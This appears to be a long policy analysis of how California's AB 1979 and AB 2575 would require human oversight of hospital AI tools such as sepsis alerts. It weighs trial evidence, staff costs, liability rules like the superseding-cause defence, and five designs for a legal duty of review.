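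The trial was too small to settle the question. It would have needed about 4,800 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in intensive-care transfers from 18% to 15%. It also changed two things at once, since the control group had neither a visible alert nor a team responding to it.

Other trials share that limitation. Critical Care Reviews describes a trial at five Saudi hospitals, where wards switched in stages from hidden sepsis alerts to visible ones. Amusa and colleagues list another staged trial in which a digital warning system on hospital wards led to no change in deaths, intensive-care admissions or length of stay. Both test whether showing alerts to staff helps.

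Pooled results do not isolate the effect of human review either. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems, with a plausible range of 9% to 29%. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covered only machine-learning alerts in emergency care, and only three of its 11 studies measured the effects on care or patients. Two of these, the San Diego and TREWS studies, reported better survival but were not randomised. The third, a randomised trial in Thailand, found that patients received antibiotics sooner.

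### The missing trial

None of these trials randomised the review step by comparing the same tool at the same threshold with and without a reviewer. The case for a legal duty of case-by-case review lacks that evidence.

Such a trial could test Kaiser's arrangement by sending alerts directly to the ward team in one group of wards and through a screening nurse in the other. A doctor would decide on treatment in both groups, so the software would not treat patients by itself. A different version, closer to a legal duty, could require clinicians in one group to record a judgement on every alert and leave those in the other free to ignore alerts.

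The number of patients needed is a serious obstacle, because the review is only one part of a programme and its separate effect is probably small. Suppose 16% of flagged patients die without the extra review. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%, the trial would need about 41,000 flagged patients. Kaiser's 19 hospitals took three and a half years to record 43,949 stays by flagged patients. The trial would need even more patients if it assigned whole wards instead of individuals.

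A smaller trial could measure how soon septic patients received antibiotics, how many patients received antibiotics they didn't need, and how much staff time the review took. It should also follow patients who triggered no alert, since staff could give them less attention while responding to those who did.

### When review delays treatment

Clinicians evaluated 53 of every 100 TREWS alerts within an hour, another 20 within three hours and 16 later still. They never evaluated the other 11. These figures do not measure delays in treatment, because a doctor may treat a patient first and evaluate the alert afterwards. But if a hospital prohibited treatment until someone had confirmed the alert, and clinicians responded no faster, nearly half of the flagged patients would wait more than an hour for treatment.

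The Thai trial suggests that such a delay could easily cancel the benefit of an alert. With the software, 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under standard care. If review delayed antibiotics past the first hour for about eight in every 100 septic patients, that gain would disappear.

How much a delay matters depends on how early the warning comes. Kaiser designed its alerts to give 12 hours' notice and not to need an immediate response, so a remote nurse has time to read the chart. At one health system, the revised Epic model's median warning was only 1.9 hours, so an hour's wait for a reviewer would use up more than half of it.

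Hospitals can avoid some of the delay by having staff review the patient while others prepare treatment. Amusa and colleagues describe an alert in a surgical intensive-care unit that let nurses call a junior doctor, a pharmacist and the charge nurse to the bedside together. The time to antibiotics fell from 4.2 hours to 1.6. The study was small and had no control group from the same period, so other changes may have contributed.

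Skipping the review can also harm patients. Clinicians did not confirm sepsis in 62% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. If a hospital had given antibiotics to every flagged patient, many would have received drugs they did not need, with a risk of side effects and antibiotic resistance. Studies that count deaths only among septic patients do not measure this benefit of review. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine what happened to patients who set off the alert but did not have sepsis.

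### Staff time taken from other patients

Kaiser could spread the cost of its remote nurses across 21 hospitals, including the two where it piloted the system. Escobar and colleagues warn that many hospitals may not be able to do the same.

They also checked whether attention to flagged patients had harmed the others. Among almost 505,000 stays in which the patient never reached the threshold, the risk of death was no higher with the programme. These patients went home very slightly later, as their chance of discharge on any given day was about 2% lower than before. Any harm to them therefore appears to have been small.

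This reassurance applies to a programme with nurses set aside for the work, not to a hospital that adds the reviews to the duties of nurses who already have a full load of patients. Even at Kaiser, Elven Mitchell, the Modesto nurse, objected that such checks take time away from the bedside.

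## What are the arguments for and against a legal duty?

Unions, hospitals and doctors in California all say that a clinician should have the final say over a patient's care. They disagree about whether a hospital should have to show that a clinician considered the software's output, and about who should pay when no clinician did. Researchers who study how people supervise software question whether a reviewer makes anyone safer. Many of these arguments support only one form of oversight (case-by-case review, retained authority or system-level oversight), even when the people making them ask for "human oversight" in general.

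### What the record leaves out

The California Nurses Association, which sponsored AB 1979 and co-sponsored AB 2575, bases its argument on what nurses see at the bedside. Its president, Sandy Reding, calls nurses "the last line of defense" in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, and says they catch errors every day that would otherwise reach patients, but she gives no figures. Software can use only what someone has entered in the record, though, and a nurse may know more, as Adam Hart did when he saw his patient's dialysis catheter.

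Clinicians may also know the cause of a pattern that software has only learned from data. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, describes a hospital that trained models on 15,000 pneumonia patients to find those at greatest risk. One of the most accurate models recommended treating people with asthma as outpatients. These patients had died less often than others in the data because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and automatically gave them more care. The model did not account for that extra care, and following its recommendation would have removed it.

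A doctor at the bedside would probably have rejected such advice. But the error was found during testing, so the case supports system-level oversight at least as well as a reviewer for each patient.

Hospitals reply that clinicians also reject good advice. *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (California Hospital Association, 2026), a letter to state senators from a coalition of health organisations, objects that the bill would let workers "subjectively determine" whether to use potentially life-saving information. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) defends clinical judgement but accepts part of this point. It argues that clinicians fail in their professional responsibility if they decline, without good reason, to use a tool proven to reduce error.

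Bedside knowledge is a reason for nurses to keep their authority, because a nurse who has information the software lacks must be free to act on it. It is a reason to require review of every alert only where a nurse would learn something important from the review and would not otherwise do it.

### A person who can answer for the decision

Omeljančiuk and colleagues, bioethicists at the Lithuanian University of Health Sciences, give a moral argument for human control. They borrow the medical ethicist Edmund Pellegrino's idea that a clinician has to answer three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Software can help with the first two, but the third depends on the patient's values and circumstances, and the patient needs someone who has promised to act for their good.

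They argue that only someone who understands moral norms, acts consciously and accepts responsibility can make that promise. Software meets none of these conditions, however accurate it is. If a hospital leaves the third question to software, the patient is vulnerable and has nobody to trust.

One reply is that the law can hold an organisation responsible without finding a responsible individual. A patient can sue a hospital, and may care more about compensation or a safer ward than about whose name is in the record. But an organisation cannot talk with a patient at the bedside and explain why one treatment is recommended over another, and a later lawsuit does not replace that conversation.

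A stronger objection is that a named clinician may not have thought about the decision. A doctor who accepts 40 suggestions with one click takes formal responsibility for 40 patients without considering what should be done for any of them.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues propose requirements beyond a signature: clinical judgement should take priority, hospitals should not force clinicians to follow software, clinicians should keep their authority, outputs should be traceable and explainable, and patients should know about the software. These requirements support leaving authority with clinicians and go further than AB 1979 on openness with patients, but they do not require every output to be examined.

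The argument also applies unevenly to safety monitoring. A sepsis alert mainly suggests an answer to Pellegrino's first question, what can be wrong. A responsible person is needed more at the next step, when someone decides whether to treat the patient, withhold treatment or send the patient home.

### Pressure to save staff time

Unions also argue that unless the law protects human judgement, employers will remove it to save money. According to World Journal, Michelle Gutierrez Vo, also a president of the nurses' association, told the Mercury News that employers were using AI for work that nurses and doctors should do, and would deny doing so. Mia Bonta, who wrote AB 1979, warned against relying exclusively on AI "to do things quicker and cheaper".

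Hospitals have an incentive to cut review because doing so saves staff time immediately, while the resulting mistakes may be rare, hard to trace and harmful mainly to patients. A legal minimum would also protect a careful hospital from competitors that save money by reviewing less.

In *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (June 2026), the California Hospital Association replied that professionals already "retain full oversight and responsibility at all times" and that licensing boards enforce the standard of care. Existing law does offer some protection. According to the Assembly Committee on Health, California's attorney general advised in January 2025 that using AI to override a licensed provider's view of a patient's needs may violate the state's ban on corporations practising medicine.

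The unions offer little evidence that hospitals have already removed human review. World Journal reports that spokespeople for Bonta and the nurses' association gave no examples of current hospital practices that AB 1979 would prohibit. Kaiser disputes its therapists' account of how it screens mental-health patients, so their account is not conclusive evidence.

Unions also have an interest in protecting jobs. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said AB 2575 would ensure that AI tools "do not replace our jobs". A rule that reserves work for licensed staff protects their jobs whether or not it helps patients. The unions' interest is a reason to ask for evidence of the effect on patients as well, though it does not refute the argument.

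Of all the arguments for a duty, this one gives the most support to case-by-case review. Financial pressure gives a hospital a reason to cut the time nurses need to disagree with the AI. It does not directly threaten their freedom to disagree, which costs the hospital almost nothing, so a law that protects only that freedom would still let the hospital cut the time.

### Uneven voluntary checks

The hospital association also told senators in its June letter that "each AI tool undergoes an extensive review process" before use, and that hospitals continue using a tool only with thorough assessment and ongoing monitoring. The national survey does not support this claim for American hospitals generally, since only 58% of those with predictive AI had evaluated most of their models after launch.

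California's hospitals may do better than the national average. But according to the Assembly Committee on Health, many of them told an inquiry begun by the state's attorney general in August 2022 that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They also said they lacked insight into how vendors modelled the data.

The bill's supporters overstated the problem in turn. Health Access California, a consumer group, told the committee that only 9% of health facilities had tested their models for bias in real-world conditions. In the national survey, 44% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had tested most of their models for bias in 2023. The two figures may use different definitions of testing, but the 9% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many hospitals do any bias testing.

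Uneven checking supports a duty of system-level oversight but gives little support to the other two arrangements. A nurse who examines every alert cannot make up for a hospital's failure to measure how many septic patients its software misses. The strongest counterargument comes from England, where about 70% of health software deployments have no documented assessment despite a legal duty to carry one out. An unenforced duty may change little, but that is as much an argument for inspection as against the duty.

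### False assurance

In 2022 the researcher Ben Green published an influential criticism of laws that require people to oversee government algorithms. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes and extends it. Green argues that these laws assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the requirement is harmful as well as ineffective, because it reassures the public about a flawed tool and gives the agency "a loophole" to adopt the tool and escape blame for the results.

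Wilson and colleagues call the resulting publicity "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates its care for the environment. A supplier says there is a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person sees, when they can intervene, or whether intervening has any effect.

Laws can reward this vagueness. Wilson and colleagues point to the AI Liability Directive, an EU proposal to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. It excluded systems in which a human played a role, so suppliers had a reason to say that their products involved a human. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

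The 2023 diagnostic experiment with ordinary and biased AI models gives Green's argument some support in medicine. The Assembly Committee on Health reports that clinicians were right 73% of the time without help, 76% to 78% with a well-designed model, and 62% with a systematically biased one. These clinicians were in effect doing case-by-case review, and they did worse with the biased model than alone. Bonta cited the experiment in support of AB 1979. She concluded that a human in the loop "is not a panacea", in a statement included in the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026).

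According to Omeljančiuk and colleagues, review can also fail when the software agrees with a clinician's first impression, because the clinician then tends to stop questioning it. They cite research that put the resulting "false confirmation" errors at 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on the accuracy of the clinician and the system. Recording a judgement before seeing the output might reduce automation bias, but it would not prevent these errors, because the clinician and the software make the same mistake.

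The false-assurance argument only partly applies to bedside care. Green wrote about government decisions, where an official reviewing a case file often has the same information as the algorithm. A nurse can gather new information, for example by taking another blood-pressure reading. Some medical reviewers also correct far more errors than they introduce, as the clinicians in the knee-scan experiment did.

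If the law stopped requiring a reviewer, a hospital might keep using a flawed tool with less supervision rather than abandon it. Human review creates false assurance mainly when a law or a hospital treats the reviewer as proof that the tool is safe.

The argument therefore counts against relying on case-by-case review alone. It counts even more heavily against relying on retained authority alone, because a hospital can meet that standard with a written policy while its staff ignore the alerts. It supports system-level oversight. Green proposes that before an agency starts using an algorithm, it should have to justify that use and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works.

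### Useful tools and broad definitions

Hospitals mainly complained that the early versions of AB 1979 would ban useful software. In March 2026 the California Hospital Association said the bill would prohibit a range of tools, including early sepsis alerts, warnings about laboratory results, risk scores, draft discharge instructions and the summaries nurses use at shift handovers.

This was a fair objection to the March text, whose ban would have protected human judgement by depriving it of information.

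The objection was weaker after lawmakers replaced the ban in April. In May, Farouk (2026) argued for the association in *AB 1979 (Bonta)* that the definitions still covered almost everything clinicians did with AI. His examples included a deterioration score, a recommendation about medicines and a discharge summary drafted by software that listens to consultations. But by then the bill regulated how hospitals made decisions, so they could keep all these tools if a professional exercised independent judgement. In late June, the association was still telling senators that the bill would prohibit AI in health care.

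Farouk also saw a conflict with California's Data Exchange Framework, which requires hospitals to share patient records electronically. Hospitals use software to sort the shared records and show clinicians what they need. He argued that the April text would require a hospital to prove that clinicians did not rely solely on that software. The two requirements did not directly conflict, because a hospital could share records and still let a doctor decide what to do with them. But his concern about the burden of proof was reasonable, since hospital logs rarely record what a clinician was thinking.

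The coalition opposing AB 2575 had a similar complaint about the bill's disclosure rules. It wrote in its August letter that the required notices were designed as if every tool were a modern AI model, so hospitals would have to fill in categories that did not apply to older software.

A broad definition matters more for some duties than for others. A duty to let clinicians disagree would add little burden even if it covered every drug-interaction checker, because prescribers already override most of these checkers' warnings. A duty to examine and document every output would be very burdensome under the same definition. Lawmakers could narrow the definition to AI, as California did, but that would leave out older tools that influence care in the same way.

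### The cost to small hospitals

In the August letter, the coalition argued that compliance costs the same regardless of an organisation's size, and would therefore be hardest on "safety-net" providers, the hospitals and clinics that treat many poor and uninsured patients.

This argument is stronger against some duties than others, because reviewing alerts takes more time as the number of patients rises. Suppose a hospital uses the lower alert threshold from Mass General Brigham, which flagged 21.2% of visits, and a nurse spends five minutes on each flagged patient. Suppose also that testing the tool takes an analyst 300 hours, whatever the hospital's size. Both times are invented for illustration.

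| Emergency visits a year | Review of alerts | Review per visit | Testing the tool | Testing per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 53 hours | 1.1 minutes | 300 hours | 6 minutes |
| 60,000 | 1,060 hours | 1.1 minutes | 300 hours | 0.3 minutes |

In this example, review costs both hospitals the same per visit, but testing costs the small hospital 20 times as much per visit as the larger one. The coalition's argument therefore applies mainly to system-level oversight and paperwork, which are the duties that the evidence on uneven checking supports. The small hospitals that most need help with testing are also the least able to pay for it.

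The averages don't show how much review can disrupt care in a small hospital, which may have only one or two nurses on a ward at night. An alert that takes five minutes to review can take a nurse away from a patient who needs immediate attention. A large hospital can more easily give the work to a dedicated nurse.

California's legislature passed a duty of case-by-case review for psychotherapy this year. SB 903 would have required licensed professionals to review and approve AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans and triage decisions, according to Holland & Knight. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* reports that opponents said clinicians would constantly have to sign off on AI activity, even when it was routine.

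Governor Newsom vetoed SB 903 because he thought its definitions and scope were broad enough to harm legitimate clinical tools. His veto does not show that he would reject a narrower duty of review. But the complaint about routine approvals would be stronger on a ward, where alerts arrive all day, than in therapy, where a therapist can usually consider a treatment plan between appointments.

### When the software is better than the reviewer

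A reviewer corrects some of the software's errors but also overrules some of its correct outputs. As the software improves, there are fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs that the reviewer might overrule, so at some level of accuracy review starts to do more harm than good.

A hypothetical reviewer who corrects half of all wrong outputs and overrules 5% of correct ones would have the following effect on 1,000 outputs.

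| Software's accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 60 fewer errors |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 fewer errors |
| 96% | 20 | 48 | 28 more errors |

The break-even accuracy is the share of errors the reviewer corrects, divided by the sum of that share and the share of correct outputs the reviewer makes wrong. Here it is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05), or about 91%.

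Research outside hospitals suggests that the problem is common. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than 100 studies, in which people working with AI performed worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate than the people, and better than either where the people were more accurate. The combination tended to lose accuracy in decision tasks and gain in tasks that involved creating something.

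The comparison is demanding, because a doctor with AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do much better than the doctor would have done unaided. If a hospital does not intend to let software act by itself, the comparison with the unaided doctor matters more.

The break-even point also depends heavily on the reviewer. In the knee-scan experiment, clinicians corrected about two-thirds of the AI's errors and wrongly changed at most about 1% of its correct answers. At those rates, review would help until the software was about 98% accurate. Sepsis alerts are far less accurate than that, since only 12% of the patients whom the original Epic model flagged in Michigan had sepsis.

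Counting errors also treats them as equally serious. A reviewer who stops ten unnecessary courses of antibiotics but dismisses one correct sepsis warning may leave patients worse off, even though the number of errors has fallen.

This argument applies only to case-by-case review, and only when a tool has become more accurate than its reviewers. A hospital cannot know whether that has happened without measuring the accuracy of both, so the argument depends on good system-level oversight. The argument also counts against writing a permanent duty of review into law for a particular type of software, because the duty could remain in force after the reason for it has gone.

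### Who is liable when the software is wrong?

California law makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. When software contributes to an injury, the patient may have a claim against several parties. A clinician may have fallen below the standard of care by following an obviously wrong output or dismissing a correct one. A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, including its nurses, and may also have been negligent itself, for example by choosing an untested tool or setting an unsafe threshold. A developer may have designed the software badly or failed to warn of its limits.

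Courts can divide responsibility among the parties by comparative fault, meaning each party's share of the blame. Suppose a patient loses $1 million because a program recommended the wrong drug and a nurse gave it. A jury might assign 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the nurse. The developer's share would be $500,000, and the hospital would normally cover the nurse's share as well as its own.

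A developer can also argue that the nurse's failure to override the program was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the legal link between the original mistake and the injury. If the argument succeeds, the developer pays nothing, and the patient has to recover the money from the hospital and the nurse.

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code prohibits a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But it does not stop a developer or hospital from blaming the person who was supposed to supervise the AI.

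AB 2575 would have closed part of that gap. The April text, reproduced in the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), covered anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical decision support system. It would have barred them from arguing that a health worker's failure to override an output was a superseding cause that ended their own liability. Holland & Knight describe the final version in much the same terms and say it would have limited a key way for vendors to shift liability to clinicians.

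The clause was narrower than its supporters sometimes suggested. It did not give workers immunity for AI errors, although the office of Liz Ortega, the bill's author, said in a fact sheet that they should not be liable for such errors when they used their professional judgement. Under the April text, a developer could still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's comparative fault. In the example, the developer could not have escaped liability altogether by blaming the nurse, but it could have tried to persuade the jury that she was 60% at fault instead of 20%.

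It is also uncertain how often the clause would have changed the outcome of a case. Courts are generally reluctant to treat someone's later negligence as a superseding cause if it was foreseeable. Automation bias is well known, so a developer would find it hard to argue that a nurse following its software was unforeseeable. The clause might have mattered more in settlement negotiations, where a defence can reduce an offer even if it would probably fail at trial.

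The clause would have mattered most to hospitals when an independent doctor failed to override an output. A hospital normally pays for its own nurses' negligence, so it rarely gains from blaming a nurse, but it could gain a great deal from blaming a doctor it does not employ.

Newsom vetoed AB 2575, so the superseding-cause defence remains available in California. Both reasons Holland & Knight report for the veto concern the bill's separate protection against retaliation, not the clause on this defence. Newsom thought it would be impractical to prove that an employer had punished someone "solely" for an override, and that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

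The European Union has enacted a stronger rule. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect and another party's mistake both contributed to an injury, the manufacturer cannot use that mistake to reduce what it owes the injured person, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the other party afterwards. A patient must still show that the software was defective. A missed case of sepsis does not prove this, because even a good tool misses some cases.

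According to the Assembly Committee on Health, claimants in a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth accuse the company of illegally denying claims by using algorithms in place of medical professionals. Such lawsuits give organisations a reason to attach a clinician's name to each decision, but this helps patients only if the clinician has the time and authority to change the decision.

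### Blaming the reviewer

A duty of review could make clinicians take the blame for faults they could not have seen. For example, no nurse could have found the QRISK2 coding error by looking at one patient's score. If the law had required nurses to review and approve every score, their approval of the wrong ones would still have been on record.

Ortega told the Assembly Committee on Health that workers already face pressure to defer to AI and may take the blame when its recommendations fail. A nurse may have to explain why she followed a wrong alert or overrode a correct one. The safest course for her career may be to follow the alert and call a doctor every time, but then her review would no longer be an independent check.

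The effect of a legal duty depends largely on whom the law makes responsible. In California, violating a safety statute can create a presumption of negligence. If a statute required nurses to review every alert, a nurse who missed one of 40 during a busy shift might be presumed negligent if sued. If the statute instead required hospitals to give nurses enough time to review alerts, the same lapse would raise questions about the hospital's staffing.

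Hospitals have the opposite complaint. In his May letter, Farouk objected that AB 1979 would make an institution legally responsible for "ensuring" independent judgement, which only the individual practitioner can exercise. He called this duty "structurally unenforceable". He was right that a hospital cannot guarantee what happens in a doctor's mind, but it does control the alert threshold, the number of staff and the consequences of an override, so a law can reasonably judge it on those. The July change to "reasonable steps" answered his objection while leaving the hospital with some responsibility.

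Another objection is that protecting clinicians from blame could protect bad care. The coalition warned in its August letter that AB 2575 would expose a hospital to liability if it used discipline or peer review, in which colleagues assess a clinician's work, to deal with a harmful override. In April, committee members at the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, had raised a similar concern that the protection might shield employees from professional accountability and place all of it on the employer.

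Six days after that meeting, lawmakers limited the protection to punishment based "solely" on following or overriding an output, and added the proviso about the standard of care. They also deleted a statement that workers should not be penalized for relying in good faith on technology their employer had chosen. After these changes, the coalition's claim that hospitals would have "no ability" to deal with harmful overrides was an exaggeration. The word "solely" may even have made the protection too weak, because an employer can usually find a second reason for discipline.

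Requiring individual clinicians to review every case could expose them to unfair blame, which is a strong objection to such a duty. Retained authority carries less of this risk, though a hospital could still argue that the nurse was free to disagree. System-level oversight carries the least, because it gives the job of finding hidden faults to people who can see results for many patients.

### Why hospitals and doctors became neutral

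On 30 July 2026 Farouk told the Senate Appropriations Committee that the hospital association had moved from opposing AB 1979 to a neutral position. The only reason he gave was the amendments of 2 July, which had removed what was left of the duty to review decisions.

The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 doctors, also became neutral. World Journal reports that the medical association had opposed earlier versions because they would have broadly prohibited AI tools, until Bonta narrowed the wording. National Nurses United announced that both bills had passed over the opposition of hospital corporations. That was true of AB 2575, but the hospital association had by then stopped opposing AB 1979.

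The hospitals' March letter said that clinicians "retain full decision-making authority at all times", and a spokesman for the association repeated after the bill passed that clinicians should have the final say. But the hospitals had resisted a duty to ensure, and if necessary prove, that a clinician had used that authority.

Their response to AB 2575 supports this reading. In August, less than three weeks after the hospital association became neutral on AB 1979, its coalition urged senators to reject AB 2575, which would have attached consequences to interfering with a clinician's judgement. The California Medical Association also opposed the April version, although that version would have protected doctors who overrode software. One likely reason is that many doctors run their own practices. A doctor who selected software for a practice would have had to supply the notices and would have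 lost the superseding-cause defence, as a hospital would have.

The neutrality of hospitals and doctors therefore shows wide support for the principle of retained authority. It also suggests that they expect the enacted version to require few changes to how they work.

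## What forms could a legal duty take?

Lawmakers could require a person to approve every output, protect the right to override the software, or make hospitals staff a review team for high-risk alerts. They could also require a named officer to approve and monitor each tool, or let hospitals reduce review as evidence builds that the software is reliable. The table compares how these five designs would apply to two tools, a sepsis alert and software that sorts incident reports.

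| Design | Septic patients with no alert | Serious reports labelled minor | Main cost | What an inspector could verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on every output | Not covered | Covered | Time of ward and safety staff | Number and speed of approvals |
| Protected right to override | Not covered | Rarely covered | Employer's legal risk | Policies and disciplinary records |
| Review team | Not covered | Not covered | Permanent posts | Rotas and response times |
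| Named officer | Found later, by sampling | Found later, by sampling | Officer's and analysts' time | Test results and decisions |
| Shrinking review | Covered only if the tests include them | Covered at first, then sampled | High at first, then lower | Pass marks and results |

The sepsis example uses figures from the original Epic model in Michigan, where 1,000 admissions produced about 181 alerts and 47 septic patients triggered none. In the incident-report example, which is invented, a hospital receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 200 are serious. The software labels 400 reports serious, 150 of them correctly, so the other 50 serious reports are among the 9,600 labelled minor.

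### Sign-off on every output

Assuming a nurse spends five minutes on each of the 181 alerts, 1,000 admissions require about 15 hours of review. A nurse who already knows the patient may need less time, and one who has to walk to the bedside and take new readings may need more.

| Assumed time per alert | Per 1,000 admissions | Per year, at 20,000 admissions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 6 hours | 121 hours |
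| 5 minutes | 15 hours | 302 hours |
| 15 minutes | 45 hours | 905 hours |

These totals count one alert per flagged admission. If 54% of alerts were repeats, as in the children's intensive care unit described earlier, the 15 hours would become about 33.

Fifteen hours of review is not much for 1,000 admissions. But only one alert in 38 concerned a septic patient who had not received antibiotics promptly, so the hospital would spend about three hours reviewing alerts for each such patient it identified. It would spend no time on the 47 such patients who had no alert.

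Sign-off covers more errors in the incident reports, because the software gives every report a label that the reader can check. A safety officer who reads all 10,000 reports could find the 50 serious ones labelled minor. At five minutes each, this would take 833 hours a year, and the software would put the reports in a more useful order but save no reading time.

An inspector could check how many outputs staff approved and how quickly. Forty approvals in one minute would be good evidence that nobody had read the outputs, but a slower pace would not prove that anyone had thought about them. A hospital could test its safety officers more directly by adding old serious reports, deliberately labelled minor, to the queue and counting how many they catch. It could not safely test staff on a busy ward with false sepsis alerts.

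### A protected right to override

A law could protect staff from punishment for reasonably overriding the AI, as California's vetoed AB 2575 would have done. This would take almost no staff time. Employers would bear most of the burden, because they may have to defend disciplinary decisions they consider justified.

The right to override the software doesn't require a nurse to look at an alert, and it doesn't help her when the software misses a patient, because there is no alert to override. Lawmakers could partly address this by also protecting staff who call for help without an alert. A nurse who thought a patient looked septic could then call a doctor without having to justify disagreeing with a low score.

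The right would achieve very little for incident reports, because the danger is that nobody opens them. A safety officer is unlikely to be punished for changing a label from minor to serious.

An inspector could compare disciplinary records with the log of overrides to see whether managers had punished anyone for overriding an alert. The inspector could also interview staff in confidence to find out whether nurses were following alerts out of fear, which the records would not show.

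### A staffed team for high-risk alerts

Under this design, a hospital would have to send its most urgent alerts to people with time set aside to review them, as Kaiser does with its remote nurses. These reviewers could dismiss false alarms before they reached the ward and follow up correct alerts that a busy nurse might have closed.

Keeping a reviewer available at all times would take far more staff time than the reviews themselves. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would have about ten sepsis alerts a day, which would take 302 hours a year to review at five minutes each. But patients can become septic at any hour, and covering one post day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or more than five full-time nurses. Hospitals could share a team. Ten hospitals of this size would produce about four alerts an hour, which would occupy one nurse for about a third of the time, although phoning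 the wards and following up cases would add to this.

A small independent hospital would have to buy the review service from someone else. A law creating the duty might therefore need to allow shared teams or fund a regional one.

The law would also have to define "high-risk". A higher threshold makes the team's work more manageable but leaves more septic patients below it, so a hospital could cut its costs by raising the threshold. An inspector could easily check the rota, the number of alerts per nurse and the response times, but would also need to check the threshold.

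A team that read only the incident reports labelled serious would spend about 33 hours a year on them. It would correct the 250 that were actually minor, but miss all 50 serious reports without that label.

### A named officer for each tool

The law could instead make one person responsible for approving each tool and monitoring it after launch. England's clinical safety officers already do part of this job, but they need not measure a tool's accuracy on local patients.

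Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight that show where such an officer fits. In the real-time layer, someone corrects individual outputs. In the systemic layer, people look at results across many cases and change the software or how staff use it. In the compliance layer, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. In their hospital example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while clinical safety officers watch for declining performance. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can create an illusion of control if the people responsible lack the power to prevent harm. An officer who could write reports but not switch off a sepsis alert would lack that power.

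An officer can find faults that no single case reveals, but usually too late to help the patients in the sample. This design therefore protects later patients and leaves today's decisions to ward staff.

### What the officer would have to do

The hospital first runs a silent test, with the software's outputs hidden from ward staff. It then checks which patients developed sepsis and works out how many of them the software would have flagged at each possible threshold. If 7% of admissions involve sepsis, the hospital needs about 1,430 admissions to collect 100 septic patients. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year could do this in under four weeks, but one with 1,500 would need most of a year. Even with 100 septic patients, if the measured sensitivity is 33%, the true figure could be anywhere from about 24% to 42%.

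A silent test of the incident-report software is easier. Staff still read and label every report, and the officer compares their labels with the software's.

After launch, the officer has to keep looking for missed cases by examining patients the software did not flag. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would have about 16,380 such patients. Suppose clinicians review the charts of 400, chosen at random, and find 23 with sepsis. That rate implies about 940 missed cases a year. If staff have confirmed another 460 cases among the flagged patients, the tool's sensitivity is about 33%, with a plausible range of 26% to 45%.

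Reviewing the sample would take 100 hours, assuming 15 minutes per chart. An English safety officer has roughly 20 hours a year for each product, so a duty to sample would require more staff or fewer tools. The hospital could use the time better by taking more of the sample from patients who had blood cultures and antibiotics, as long as it corrected for this when calculating the total.

Larger samples are needed to estimate how common rare errors are. If a safety officer read 500 of the 9,600 incident reports labelled minor and found three serious ones, the full set could contain between about 12 and 170 serious reports. The sample would still show that the software was missing some of them, and at five minutes per report, the review would take only 42 hours.

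The officer should also watch for drift, a change in patients, equipment or treatment that may make the software less accurate. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends tracking override rates, false alarms and results for different patient groups as well as overall accuracy, because a tool can get worse in one hospital or group while its average accuracy stays the same.

### Rules for accepting a new version

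When a developer retrains a model, the hospital needs to know whether the new version is good enough to use and whether the old one is still safe in the meantime. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm that checks the two separately. It approves the new version, approves it with conditions, sends it for clinical review or rejects it. It can also raise an alarm about the version already in use.

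The team tried the system on a sepsis model built from historical intensive-care records. They tested every new version on the records of 4,067 patients, which they had kept out of the training data. The original version had a sensitivity of 72.3%. The rules rejected any version below 65% and sent a version for clinical review if it fell more than 1.5 percentage points below the original, with some exceptions. A moderate change in the incoming data led to conditional approval. For most of the tests below, the team deliberately altered the data to see whether the rules worked as intended.

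| Test | New version's sensitivity | Decision on new version | Alarm about old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from a second hospital | 80.9% | Conditional approval | No |
| Training data mixed between hospitals | 70.2% | Clinical review | No |
| 100 patients with extreme distortions | 69.7% | Approval | Yes |
| 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | Rejection | Yes |

A simple minimum of 65% would have caught only the last of these problems. The last row also shows the most serious result for a hospital. The new version is unsafe and the old one may be failing too, so staff would need a plan for working without the software.

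The third row shows why an inspector should read the rules as well as the decisions. The system approved that version even though it was slightly less sensitive than the one sent for clinical review. Afdideh and colleagues explain that a simpler set of their rules, without the separate alarm, would have sent this version for review too. There may be good reason to replace a failing model quickly, but a hospital should decide in advance whether it accepts that exception to review.

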